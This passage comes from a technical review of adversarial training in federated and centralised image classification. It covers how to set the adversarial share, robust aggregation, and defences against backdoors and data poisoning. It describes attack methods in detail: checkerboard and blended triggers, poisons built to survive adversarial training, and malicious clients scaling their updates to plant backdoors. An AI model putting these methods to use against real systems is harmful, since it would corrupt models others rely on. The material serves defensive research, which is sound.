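which is also the gradient of a loss that puts weight $r$ on the adversarial term. The two therefore push the model in the same direction on average, but they can differ in cost, because a weighted loss often uses every image twice, once clean and once altered. A client can also combine them. If it alters a fifth of its batch and counts each altered example four times, the adversarial examples carry half of the total weight. This is cheap, but the gradient is noisier because it rests on fewer attacks.

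Some loss weights are not fractions. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which studies centralised training, adds a penalty to the usual loss and reports that penalty weights between 1 and 3 suit its method on CIFAR-10. A weight of 3 in that method does not indicate how many samples to alter.

The share of clients that train adversarially is easy to mistake for $K/N$. In *QFAL* (El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues, 2025), 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of clients trained adversarially, and each of those clients altered half of every batch. The paper's captions label the client share "adversarial-data coverage", although at 100% coverage only half of the data is adversarial.

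The attacker's share describes the threat and is not set by the defender. In the benchmark *SoK* (2025), an "adversary ratio" of 0.1 means 5 of 50 clients are malicious. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which attacks models that adapt to each client at test time, varies the number of malicious clients separately from the share of samples each one poisons. If all clients hold the same amount of data and a tenth of them poison half of theirs, 5% of all the training data is poisoned.

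Even without an attacker, "50% adversarial" can describe quite different training runs. The compute figures below assume ten-step PGD and count an ordinary batch as 1.

| What "50%" refers to | Adversarial share of all training samples | Cost per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Half of every client's batch | 50% | 6 on every client |
| Equal loss weights, with each image used clean and altered | 50% | 12 on every client |
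| Half of the clients, each altering whole batches | 50% | 11 on half of the clients, 1 on the rest |
| Half of the clients, each altering half a batch | 25% | 6 on half of the clients, 1 on the rest |

### The FE-MNIST schedule

Zizzo and colleagues ran what is still the most informative federated experiment on the share $K/N$. They used FE-MNIST, which contains handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 writers. Differences between the writers make the data non-IID. Three clients took part in each of 2,500 rounds, so the average writer took part about twice. Each selected client made one pass over its data in batches of ten, using PGD with a budget of 0.3 and up to 40 steps of 0.01 to generate adversarial samples.

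Training was unstable and failed to converge when $K/N$ was 0.5 or 1.0 from the start. It worked when clients used a share of 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and a higher share for the remaining 2,300.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FedAvg | 0.0% | 82.61% |
| 0.1 for 200 rounds, then 0.5 | 27.68% | 74.81% |
| 0.1 for 200 rounds, then 0.8 | 33.69% | 72.28% |
| Centralised adversarial training | 37.21% | 82.11% |

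Zizzo and colleagues tried later shares of adversarial samples from 0.5 to 0.9 and found that 0.8 worked best. Moving from plain FedAvg to a later share of 0.5 raised robust accuracy by 27.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 7.8 points. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 raised robust accuracy by another 6.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 2.5.

That ranking may not be reliable. When the researchers tested the FE-MNIST models with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, robust accuracy dropped by 10–20%. This was more than they had expected, and they had not yet found the cause. If those are percentage points, the drop is larger than the gap between shares of 0.5 and 0.8.

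### Why a low early share helps

Centralised training on the same data also failed to converge at adversarial shares of 0.5 and 1.0, and needed the same low share early in training. Splitting the data across clients therefore can't be the whole explanation. Zizzo and colleagues took the low initial share from previous work on adversarial training and did not test why it helps, but a toy model suggests one reason.

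Suppose a classifier has one feature, which equals $a$ for one class and $-a$ for the other, and an attacker can shift it by up to ε. The classifier multiplies the feature by a weight $w$, which starts at zero. With the logistic loss, a clean example pushes $w$ up in proportion to $a$. Once $w$ is positive, an adversarial example pushes it in proportion to $a - \varepsilon$, which is negative when the attacker can flip the feature. The net push on a small positive weight is proportional to

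$$(1-r)\,a + r\,(a-\varepsilon) = a - r\varepsilon$$

so the weight grows only if $r < a/\varepsilon$. With $a = 0.1$ and ε = 0.3, that means a share below one third. At 0.1 the classifier starts to learn, and at 0.5 it stays at zero and gives every input the same score.

In a real network, the earlier layers can improve the feature as they train. If they raise $a$ above 0.24, the classifier can keep learning at a share of 0.8. On this account, the network learns features strong enough to survive the attack in the early rounds and learns to rely on them in the later rounds.

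The switch can also come too late. Convergence was much slower when Zizzo and colleagues waited until round 400. The delay leaves 2,100 rounds at the higher share instead of 2,300, which seems too small a difference to explain the slowdown alone. The model may by then have come to depend on features that an attacker can flip, and had to unlearn them. The late switch saves only about 7% of the computation over the full run, even though a batch takes 5 times as much computation as an ordinary one at a share of 0.1 and 33 times as much at 0.8.

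### Other estimates of the best share

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a much lower share was enough. Its method, pFedDef, trains a personalised model for each client, so that an attacker inside the federation does not hold an exact copy of its victim's model. On CIFAR-10, raising the share increased robust accuracy and gradually lowered clean accuracy, but both changed very little above 0.3. With ten-step PGD, a share of 0.3 takes 4 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 6 times for 0.5.

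Robustness also depended on the age of the adversarial examples, which clients in pFedDef generate and reuse for several rounds. As the interval between updates grew, robustness first rose and then fell. Kim and colleagues suggest that with very frequent updates the training set changes faster than the network can adapt. Two runs with the same $K/N$ can therefore differ in robustness because one uses older examples.

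Outside federated learning, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) compared five mixes of clean and adversarial data, from 90–10 to 50–50, on a language model with 14 million parameters. The 80–20 mix did best on adversarial questions, with 66.6% exactly right. This was 12.6 points above the baseline, compared with a gain of 10.8 points for the 90–10 mix. Performance dropped sharply beyond 20% adversarial data, which the paper attributes to the model's small capacity. Strangely, the best model scored higher on the adversarial questions than on the clean ones (62.9%), so it may have partly learned the pattern of this attack.

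The quantum experiments in *QFAL* are harder to interpret. El Maouaki and colleagues trained small quantum neural networks to distinguish the digits 0, 1 and 2, with the data spread evenly across clients. The table gives accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, the same budget clients used in training.

| Share of clients training adversarially | 5 clients | 10 clients | 15 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
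| 0% | 32.13% | 37.88% | 32.19% |
| 20% | 44.61% | 37.40% | 40.90% |
| 50% | 41.40% | 38.99% | 39.18% |
| 100% | 39.08% | 42.39% | 35.84% |

El Maouaki and colleagues recommend partial coverage of 20–50%, but their results show no steady pattern. The best share is 20% with five or fifteen clients and 100% with ten. With ten clients, clean accuracy rose from 68.2% at 20% coverage to 84.5% at 50%, then fell to 73.1% at 100%, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of coverage. The comparison with 0% is also uneven, because the other models started from the finished 0% model and trained for 20 more rounds. The share reported as 50% for five clients must have been 40% or 60%, since 50% would be two and a half clients.

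These studies don't support a single best share. A small model may tolerate only 20% while another task benefits from 80%, and the right share also depends on the budget and on how often clients refresh their attacks.

### Uneven shares and robust aggregation

Clients with weak hardware may be unable to make adversarial examples, while others make plenty. In *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening*, Kim and colleagues tested whether this matters when the total stays roughly the same. They compared a setting in which each of 40 clients made 40% of its training samples adversarial with one in which only 15 of the 40 made any. If all clients had equal datasets, those 15 would have to alter all their samples to bring the total to even 37.5%. The uneven split reduced robustness by 14% when the server used the trimmed mean and by 20% when it used the median.

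The gradient formula above explains why. Suppose two clients have identical data but use shares $r_1$ and $r_2$. Their average gradients differ by

$$(r_1 - r_2)\,(g_{\text{adv}} - g_{\text{clean}})$$

so unequal shares drive honest updates apart even when the data are IID. Consider a parameter for which purely clean training gives an update of 0 and purely adversarial training gives 1. If all 40 clients use a share of 0.4, they all send about 0.4, and every aggregation rule returns 0.4. If 15 clients send 1 and 25 send 0, the plain average is 0.375, but the median is 0. A trimmed mean that drops the four largest and four smallest values gives 0.34, and one that drops eight at each end gives 0.29. Krum would adopt the update of a client that did no adversarial training.

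In this example the median discards all of the adversarial training and the trimmed mean discards part of it, so the two rank in the same order as in the experiment. A server that adopts the median to resist poisoning could therefore lose much of its protection against evasion, even if no client is malicious. The wider spread of honest updates also helps malicious clients. The standard deviation of those updates rises in this example from about zero to 0.48, which lets the attack in *A Little Is Enough* make larger changes without being detected.

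### Passing robustness between clients

Several methods, including pFedDef, let well-equipped clients do adversarial training on behalf of others. In pFedDef, the server sets a target share of adversarial examples for the whole federation, and each client has a cap that reflects its hardware. Clients that can't reach the target use their cap. The others raise their share in small steps until they reach their own cap or the extra examples no longer bring the federation closer to the target. The procedure compares totals within each of three groups of similar data, so a client mainly makes up for others whose data resemble its own. If half of a set of similar clients could make no adversarial examples and the target were 0.3, the other half would raise their share to 0.6.

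This raised robustness most when few clients had spare capacity, and it left clean accuracy unchanged. It also makes the shares more uneven, and the median and trimmed mean did badly when shares were uneven. Kim and colleagues warn that pFedDef may not be compatible with robust aggregation anyway, because its clients train several models at once and the server averages each separately. Compared with ordinary federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10, pFedDef's personalisation raised accuracy under attacks from other clients from 30% to 48%, but lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 66%.

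Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, instead pass robustness through batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activations using a stored mean and variance. Adversarial examples shift these activations, so their method, FedRBN, stores one set of statistics for clean inputs and another for adversarial inputs. It works as follows:

1. Well-equipped clients train on clean and adversarial images with equal loss weights and send the server both sets of statistics.
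2. For each of the other clients, the server estimates the missing adversarial statistics by averaging those of the well-equipped clients. Clients whose clean statistics resemble the recipient's get more weight.
3. The recipient freezes the estimated statistics and trains on its clean images under both sets, again with equal weights. This doubles the cost of ordinary training, whereas seven-step PGD on every image multiplies it by about nine.

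Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN on 50 users with digit images from five sources. Robust accuracy was 62.0% when every user trained adversarially and 55.8% when only a fifth did, which cut total computation by about 60%. The same change lowered the robust accuracy of plain federated adversarial training from about 58% to 43%. Sharing the statistics alone gave 51.0%, so the extra training in step 3 accounts for nearly five points of FedRBN's 55.8%. On DomainNet, a harder set of photographs and drawings, FedRBN's robust accuracy fell from 35.7% to 28.1%.

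The savings depend on trusting the clients that supply the statistics. With the default setting, step 2 gives a client about 148 times the weight of one whose similarity score is 0.05 lower. A malicious client that could imitate a victim's clean statistics might therefore determine most of the adversarial statistics that the victim receives. Hong and colleagues say that FedRBN can work alongside robust aggregation, but their experiments include no malicious clients.

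### A procedure for setting the share

The evidence supports a way of searching for a share better than it supports any particular number.

1. Fix the perturbation budget and the test attack first. The test attack should use more steps and restarts than the training attack.
2. Work out what the weakest client can afford. If it can spend $C$ times the cost of ordinary training and the attack takes $S$ steps, its share can be at most $(C-1)/S$. A client that can spend four times the ordinary cost on ten-step PGD can reach 0.3.
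3. Start at about 0.1 and save the model once clean accuracy is rising steadily. On FE-MNIST, 200 rounds were enough.
4. From that saved model, train separate copies at shares such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for the same number of rounds, with several random seeds each.
5. Choose the lowest share whose robust accuracy is within the variation between seeds of the best one.
6. If the server uses the median or trimmed mean, give all clients the same share, even if some could afford more.

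The share is probably too high if the loss stops falling soon after the switch, or if the model begins to give most inputs the same label. In either case, it makes sense to return to the saved model and try a smaller jump. The share is also too high if a further increase lowers clean accuracy without raising robust accuracy under the stronger test attack. It is probably too low if clean accuracy stays close to that of plain FedAvg while robust accuracy stays near zero, or if robust accuracy still climbs clearly with each increase. A large gap between robust accuracy under the training attack and under a stronger test attack is more ambiguous, but it can mean that the training attack is too weak, in which case more PGD steps may help more than a higher share.

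The share of adversarial samples is difficult to tune in practice because the server has no client data to test on. Zizzo and colleagues point out that careful tuning isn't feasible in every federated system. Clients can measure accuracy on their own held-out data and report it, but a malicious client can report false results.

Tuning the share for robust accuracy doesn't tune it against poisoning. The tuning experiments above measure evasion with honest clients, and a malicious client can ignore the share. Kim and colleagues tested pFedDef and ordinary federated adversarial training with 10 of 40 clients scrambling their labels, and both methods limited the resulting loss of accuracy. But the test used only a share of 0.5, so it can't show whether 0.3 or 0.8 would have done better. The same caution applies to the 90% share that researchers have tested against attacks made through unlearning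 requests. To tune against a particular poisoning attack, the defender has to repeat step 4 with malicious clients present and compare the attack's success rate at each share.

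## When adversarial training stops backdoors and poisoned data in ordinary training

Adversarial training is most likely to work against poisoned data when all the training data is pooled, because the defender can perturb every example, including the poisoned ones. A federated server can't force a malicious client to perturb its data. Researchers ran most of the direct tests between 2020 and 2023, and the results conflict. The defence cut a backdoor's success rate from 98% to below 5% in one experiment, but raised the rate from 64% to nearly 100% in another.

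### Which perturbation stops which trigger

Gao and colleagues varied both the trigger and the perturbations used in training. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and planted several backdoors, two of which account for most of what they learned. The patch trigger replaces a 3 × 3 square of pixels with a checkerboard. They added it to 0.5% of the training images, all from the target class, so the labels stayed correct. The blended trigger mixes a faint picture $t$ of Hello Kitty into the whole image $x$:

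$$\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t$$

with α = 0.1. They added it to 5% of the training images and relabelled those as the target class.

The defence used pixel changes of up to ε, and also spatial adversarial examples, which move pixels slightly without changing their brightness. This warps the image slightly, in a way chosen to raise the loss. The budget limits how far the warp's parameters may differ from their values for an unwarped image.

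| Trigger | Perturbation in training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 94.82% | 100% |
| Patch | Pixel changes, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | Pixel changes, 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Patch | Adversarial warps, 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch | Random warps, 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended | None | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | Pixel changes, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
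| Blended | Random pixel noise, 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |

Adversarial training with pixel changes stopped the patch trigger only at a perturbation budget that lowered clean accuracy by about 25 points. Training with warps stopped it while lowering clean accuracy by about 11 points. The patch trigger then worked 3.03% of the time, which is close to the rate that ordinary mistakes would produce. Warps were much less effective against the blended trigger, which still worked about 80% of the time, whereas training with small pixel changes nearly eliminated that backdoor.

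Gao and colleagues suspect that warping destroys the patch. A checkerboard of alternating black and white pixels shows how it could. Shifting the pattern sideways by half a pixel averages each black pixel with a white neighbour, which turns the whole pattern grey. This changes each pixel by half the brightness range, about sixteen times what a budget of 8/255 allows. The same shift hardly alters a picture made of broad shapes, so the faint Hello Kitty survives.

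### How adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Two years earlier, Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), had concluded that robustness to adversarial examples makes a network more vulnerable to backdoors. They put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, again without changing any labels. PGD training raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. When the trigger was a single altered pixel, the backdoor succeeded on CIFAR-10 in 69.8% of attempts after PGD training, compared with 31.1% after ordinary training.

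Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches the network to ignore features that predict the class well but are so faint that a small perturbation reverses them. The network relies instead on features that withstand the perturbation, such as a high-contrast sticker that always appears with the target class. Suppose a natural cue for the class has a strength of 0.05 and the sticker has a strength of 0.5. A training attack with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, reduces these to about 0.02 and 0.47, so the sticker goes from ten times as strong as the natural cue to about 25 times as strong.

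The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) of the paper suggested a narrower claim than a general trade-off, namely that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers that consistently accompany a class. This claim also fits Gao and colleagues' results better. They too saw the patch's success rate rise as the pixel budget grew to 12/255, so the two groups agree about patches at small pixel budgets.

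The two groups disagree about larger budgets. Weng and colleagues also trained at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and the sticker still worked in 100% of attempts, while clean accuracy fell to 62.8%, so the budget can't explain the whole difference. The amount of poison may explain more of it. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, all from a class that makes up 10% of it, so half of the target class carried the sticker, compared with one image in twenty in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The networks also differed, and neither group varied the amount of poison at 16/255.

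Trigger type alone doesn't determine whether adversarial training stops a backdoor either. Weng and colleagues also tested a watermark, which covers the whole image as the blended trigger does, and PGD training raised the attack's success rate from 84.2% to 90.9%. The watermark may have been more visible than the faint Hello Kitty, and half of the images in the class carried it, but the result still shows that adversarial training with pixel changes doesn't stop every whole-image trigger.

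The trade-off also affects other defences, such as methods that look for poisoned images by examining how a network's neurons respond to them. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, one such method did no better than picking images from the target class at random. When 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, poisoned images made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, and 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the images the method flagged.

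Adversarial training made backdoors easier to remove after training. Neural cleansing reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished network, then retrains the network on images that carry this trigger with random labels. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it reduced the sticker's success rate from 99.9% to zero and a complex watermark's from 92.7% to 1.2%. On an ordinarily trained network with a dirty-label version of the watermark, it reduced the rate only from 99.7% to 39.3%. An operator who needs robustness to evasion anyway could reasonably add neural cleansing.

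### How much of the trigger the budget must cover

A common explanation for these results, that the permitted perturbations must be large enough to cover the trigger, only partly fits the patch. It explains why small budgets fail, since they fall far short of turning a black pixel white, but not why 16/255, which is only about 6% of the brightness range, was enough in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

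Adversarial training can stop a backdoor even when its perturbation limit is smaller than the change the trigger can make to a pixel. The blended trigger shows this more clearly. With α = 0.1, it can change a pixel by up to about 25/255, yet training at 4/255 stopped it.

A rough calculation suggests that a perturbation budget ε of half the trigger's typical change per pixel can be enough to stop a backdoor. On a poisoned image, the training attack can weaken the trigger by ε at each pixel. On a clean image from another class, it can add a faint copy of the trigger with strength ε, and the network must still give the correct label. The two kinds of image become hard to tell apart once 2ε reaches the trigger's typical change per pixel.

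If the brightness of the photograph and of the Hello Kitty picture were unrelated and evenly spread over the range, the average change per pixel would be α/3. For α = 0.1 that is 8.5/255, and a budget of 4/255 can close 8/255 of that gap. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Gao and colleagues also tested stronger blends against a budget of 8/255, which can close 16/255. Adversarial training almost eliminated the backdoor at α = 0.15, where the average change would be about 13/255. At α = 0.2, where it would be 17/255, training greatly reduced the success rate but did not remove the backdoor completely. One would not expect such a crude model to match the results this well, because some pixels change far more than the average and a network could concentrate on those.

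The calculation doesn't explain why adversarial training at 16/255 stopped the patch. A checkerboard over an average photograph changes its pixels by about half the range, and the training attack closes a gap of only an eighth of the range. Perhaps a network trained against such a strong attack fits its training data too poorly to learn a pattern found in 250 images, whereas the 2,500 stickers in Weng and colleagues' experiment were enough for the pattern to be learned. Clean accuracy near 70% is consistent with this explanation.

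### Random noise and combined training

Random perturbations of the training images take far less compute than adversarial ones because they need no gradients, but they weakened triggers less when Gao and colleagues compared the two at similar clean accuracy. As the table above shows, random warps left the patch working 45% of the time and random noise left the blended trigger working 57% of the time. The adversarial versions brought both below 5%, so the direction of the perturbation evidently matters.

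Stronger random warps close much of the gap with adversarial warps. At a strength of 0.15, they reduced the patch's success rate to 9.9%, with clean accuracy of 80.5%. Clean accuracy was about four points lower than with adversarial warps and the patch's success rate was three times as high, but random warps required almost no extra computation. Raising the strength to 0.2 reduced clean accuracy to 63.9% and increased the patch's success rate to 14.2%.

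A defender doesn't know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined the two perturbations in composite adversarial training, which warps each image adversarially and then adds adversarial pixel changes. With a pixel budget of only 2/255, it reduced the average success rate of seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 97.24% to 2.44%, and none stayed above 6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a network after training, kept more accuracy (88.20%) but left a higher average success rate (7.77%), and it needs images known to be clean.

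On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the combined method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.85% to 5.46%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 75.89% to 56.18%. A blended trigger made of random noise still worked 22.88% of the time. The journal version adds a trigger that is a faint wave pattern. Pixel changes alone stopped this trigger only at 12/255, with clean accuracy of about 78%. The combined method greatly weakened the trigger but left its success rate above 10%.

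Mixing a little randomness into the adversarial perturbation recovered one or two percentage points of clean accuracy. With 90% adversarial and 10% random perturbation, the backdoors' success rates hardly changed. When the adversarial share was 60%, the defence failed in most cases.

### Training on simulated poisons

The methods so far train against altered inputs and hope that this also protects against altered training data. Geiping and colleagues instead create poisons during training and teach the network to resist their effect. Each batch goes through these steps:

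1. Split the batch at random into "poisons" and "targets", with a fraction $s$ going to the poisons.
2. Choose a false label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Run a short poisoning attack. It alters the poison images, within a budget, so that training on them would push the network towards the false label on the targets.
4. Train on the altered poisons and the unaltered targets together, with all the correct labels.

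For step 3 they mostly use gradient matching. Training on an image moves the network's parameters along a gradient, so the attack looks for alterations Δ that make the poisons' gradient point the same way as the gradient that would mislabel the target. In symbols, it minimises

$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_{\text{false}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_p + \Delta, y_p)\Big)$$

The defender takes five steps to simulate an attack, while a real attacker typically takes 250. Five can be enough because the defender attacks the actual network in its current state, whereas the real attacker works against a stand-in for the victim's network.

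With $s$ = 0.75, the defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% when the network was trained from scratch. The success rate of MetaPoison, which simulates several steps of the victim's training, fell from 69.5% to 10%. The success rate of Poison Frogs, which makes poisons resemble the target in the network's internal features, fell from 100% to 15% when only the last layer was retrained. Each figure comes from 20 trials, but the drops are too large to be chance. The test was fairly demanding because the attackers knew about the defence and prepared their poisons on a network trained with it.

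A comparison with ordinary adversarial training used Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. The poisons made up 1% of the data, and only the network's last layer was retrained.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 min |
| PGD training, ε = 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 min |
| Simulated poisons, $s$ = 0.25 | 90% | 91.24% | 31 min |
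| Simulated poisons, $s$ = 0.5 | 70% | 89.83% | 35 min |
| Simulated poisons, $s$ = 0.75 | 10% | 88.64% | 40 min |

The difference between 5% and 10% is one trial, so the advantage of simulated poisons here is that clean accuracy is eleven points higher. The fraction $s$ matters a great deal, and a defender who chose 0.5 would get little protection. Two filters that remove suspicious images did better than everything in the table, with no successful attacks and clean accuracy above 91%. But Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisons and chose a setting that favours filtering.

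Patches were harder to defend against. The attacker put a 4 × 4 patch on 5% of the training images, using either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 70% and 80% of the time, respectively. Training with random noise patches reduced the checkerboard's success rate to 30% but left the logo's at 66%. Training with patches cut from other images reduced both to about 26% and kept clean accuracy above 91%. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours and had little effect (63% and 80%), probably because the search rarely found a bad enough patch.

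Pasting in pieces of other images is the same as CutMix, a standard way of adding variety to training data. Gao and colleagues also tested CutMix on patches and found that it weakened clean-label backdoors but did badly against dirty-label ones. It takes little compute and lowers accuracy only slightly, but a defender who needs the attack's success rate to be near zero would still need something like warps.

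### Poisons that lower overall accuracy

Adversarial training has its best record against attackers who slightly alter correctly labelled images to ruin the network's overall accuracy. Tao and colleagues' theorem covers this case, provided the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. They also give an example of how the defence works.

Suppose two classes differ in one strong feature, with mean +1 or −1, and in 10,000 faint features, each with mean +0.01 or −0.01. Every feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Together, the faint features carry as much information as the strong one, and the best classifier uses all the features and reaches 92% accuracy. An attacker shifts each faint feature in the training data by 0.02, so that its mean matches the other class. A classifier trained on this data associates the faint features with the wrong classes. On clean data they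 then cancel the strong feature exactly, and accuracy drops to 50%. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 gives the faint features no weight, because an attack of that size can reverse any of them. The classifier then relies on the strong feature alone and reaches 84% accuracy.

Results on real images are similar. Tao and colleagues made six poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 with perturbations of at most 8/255. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy with clean training data and between 9.4% and 61.4% with poisoned data. PGD training reached 85.2% with clean data and between 82.8% and 86.7% with poisoned data, so poisoning lowered its accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Training with random noise of the same size instead barely helped. One of the most damaging poisons was also the simplest. It used a single random pattern for each class, took six seconds to generate, and reduced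 accuracy under ordinary training to 10.1%, apparently because the network learned the patterns and ignored the pictures.

The defender's budget could again be smaller than the attacker's. In experiments where the attacker could move each image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the defender's best budget was between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the poison. The theorem's condition is safe but not the best choice in practice.

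*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) used a more direct attack. Fowl and colleagues ran PGD against a network trained on clean images and released the adversarial examples, with their correct labels, as training data. A new ResNet-18 trained on these reached 6.25% accuracy, worse than guessing. A picture of a dog altered so that the first network classifies it as a cat still has the label "dog", so the new network learns to associate cat features with that label and then misclassifies real cats. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the images to match the alterations, accuracy rose to 75.69%.

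One version of the poison left an undefended network with about 7% accuracy. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01%, while the best of the other defences reached 24.61%.

However, these attacks require the attacker to control nearly all the data. Ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy when a tenth of the training set was clean, and 93.7% when 80% was clean. In either case, an operator would lose more accuracy by switching to adversarial training than by ignoring the poison. Adversarial training lowers accuracy more on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.1% to 47.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on clean data. So the strongest evidence for the defence concerns an attacker who can alter the whole dataset, which a few malicious clients can't do.

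### Attacks designed to survive adversarial training

Most of these accuracy-lowering poisons rely on faint features, so an attacker who expects adversarial training can build the poison from strong ones. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) does this with an attack called ADVIN. The attack uses an adversarially trained network to craft the alterations, because such a network relies only on features that survive perturbation. It also pushes every image of a class towards the same wrong class, such as all cats towards deer, so that the false association is consistent. The attacker alternates between altering the images and training the crafting network on them with the wrong labels.

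Both choices were necessary, because alterations crafted on an ordinary network or towards randomly chosen classes had almost no effect on adversarial training. The full method reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 85.14% to 56.52% on clean images and from 51.71% to 0.57% under PGD. The network's robust accuracy on the poisoned training data was above 90%, so an operator who checked only that data would have thought the training had gone very well.

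The attack altered the whole training set with a budget of 32/255, four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. It therefore doesn't contradict Tao and colleagues' theorem, which applies only when the defender matches the attacker's budget. Matching 32/255 would greatly reduce clean accuracy, which was already down to about 70% when Gao and colleagues trained at 16/255. The larger budget alone did part of the damage, since an older poison designed for ordinary training reduced robust accuracy to 13.34% at the same budget.

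Gao and colleagues tried to design a backdoor against their own defence and failed. Their attacker altered 1% of the training images to make an adversarially trained network learn a hidden trigger. The backdoor worked in fewer than 3% of attempts against training at 8/255, about the rate of ordinary mistakes. But the attack was weak, reaching only 48.7% against ordinary training even at 16/255. Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation problem was too hard for their method. Their failure is therefore little evidence that a better attacker would fail too. Another reason for caution is that Grond kept its success rate under adversarial training in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*.

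*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a clean-label trigger will work on new images if it is adversarial noise for a cleanly trained network, looks similar on every image, and is easy to learn. The bound on the attacker's failure rate is roughly proportional to the network's loss on the poisoned training set divided by the poisoned fraction of the target class, so the guarantee is strong only when the network fits the poisoned data closely.

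Adversarial training can prevent a network from closely fitting poisoned training data. In the MNIST experiment of *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, which used dirty (false) labels, a PGD-trained network's error on its training set rose from 2% without poison to 33% at the highest level of poison. The backdoor then succeeded only 5% of the time, so the network had apparently not learned most of the poisoned images, whose labels conflicted with the picture. Weng and colleagues' stickers came with correct labels, so the network could use them without contradicting the rest of the image.

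Even a success rate near zero doesn't prove that the backdoor has gone. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) finds that attacks on a backdoored network can often reach the target class through triggers that the attacker never planted. The paper also warns that such an attack may have found an ordinary adversarial example unrelated to the backdoor. If clean data are available, a defender can partly distinguish the two by running the same attack on a network trained the same way on those data.

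Riaz and Yu (2026) show in *Low-ASR Backdoors* that attackers can deliberately lower a backdoor's success rate by weakening the link between trigger and target class during training. Several leading defences then fail against the backdoor. A weak backdoor may still be useful. At a 20% success rate, an attacker who can submit five different inputs has about a 67% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent.

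### When the success rate falls

To stop a backdoor, the perturbations used in training must damage the trigger more than the natural features of the class. Warps work against small checkerboard triggers, and small pixel changes work against faint blended ones. When the trigger is unknown, the combined method is the best-supported choice, provided that a loss of about 13 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is acceptable.

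For the defence to work, the poison must also be fairly rare. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues raised the share of images with a dirty-label patch. Training with warps at a budget of 0.075 worked at most levels but not at 10%. The combined method substantially reduced the attack's success rate at 5% and 10% but did not eliminate the backdoor. These results also support the guess that the amount of poison explains part of the disagreement with Weng and colleagues.

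The conditions are easier to meet for poisons that lower overall accuracy. The labels must be correct and the alterations small. Adversarial training with almost any sensible perturbation budget then recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it is only worthwhile when most of the data is poisoned.

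## Backdoors planted by clients in federated training

A malicious client can leave its poisoned images out of adversarial training and train on the trigger at full strength, while the honest clients never see the trigger. The attacker also decides what to send to the server, and it can return in later rounds to restore the backdoor if honest training has weakened it.

### One malicious client among 20

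Suppose 20 clients take part in a round and the server weights them equally. The attacker wants to raise a parameter from 0 to 1, and the other 19 clients each raise it by 0.01. If the attacker sends a change of 1, the average change is (1 + 0.19)/20, or about 0.06. If the attacker multiplies its change by 20, the average is (20 + 0.19)/20, or about 1.01, which cancels the dilution from averaging. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, list this as the model replacement attack.

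The factor of 20 depends on how the server averages. If the server weights clients by the amount of data they report, and the honest clients hold 500 examples each, an attacker that claims to hold 9,500 gets half of the total weight and only has to double its update. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks and defences, weights clients equally to prevent this. A server can also move the global model only part of the way towards the average. If it moves a tenth of the way, the attacker would need a factor of 200. Dao and colleagues found that these smaller steps slow the backdoor's entry but also make it last longer after the attack stops, because the honest updates that would erase it are scaled down too.

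An update 20 times the usual size is conspicuous, and an attacker that can return every round doesn't need one. Let $b$ be the strength of the backdoor in the global model, from 0 to 1, and let $h$ be the fraction of it that an honest client's training removes in one round. If the attacker always sends a model with the full backdoor, then

$$b_{t+1} = 0.05 + 0.95\,(1-h)\,b_t$$

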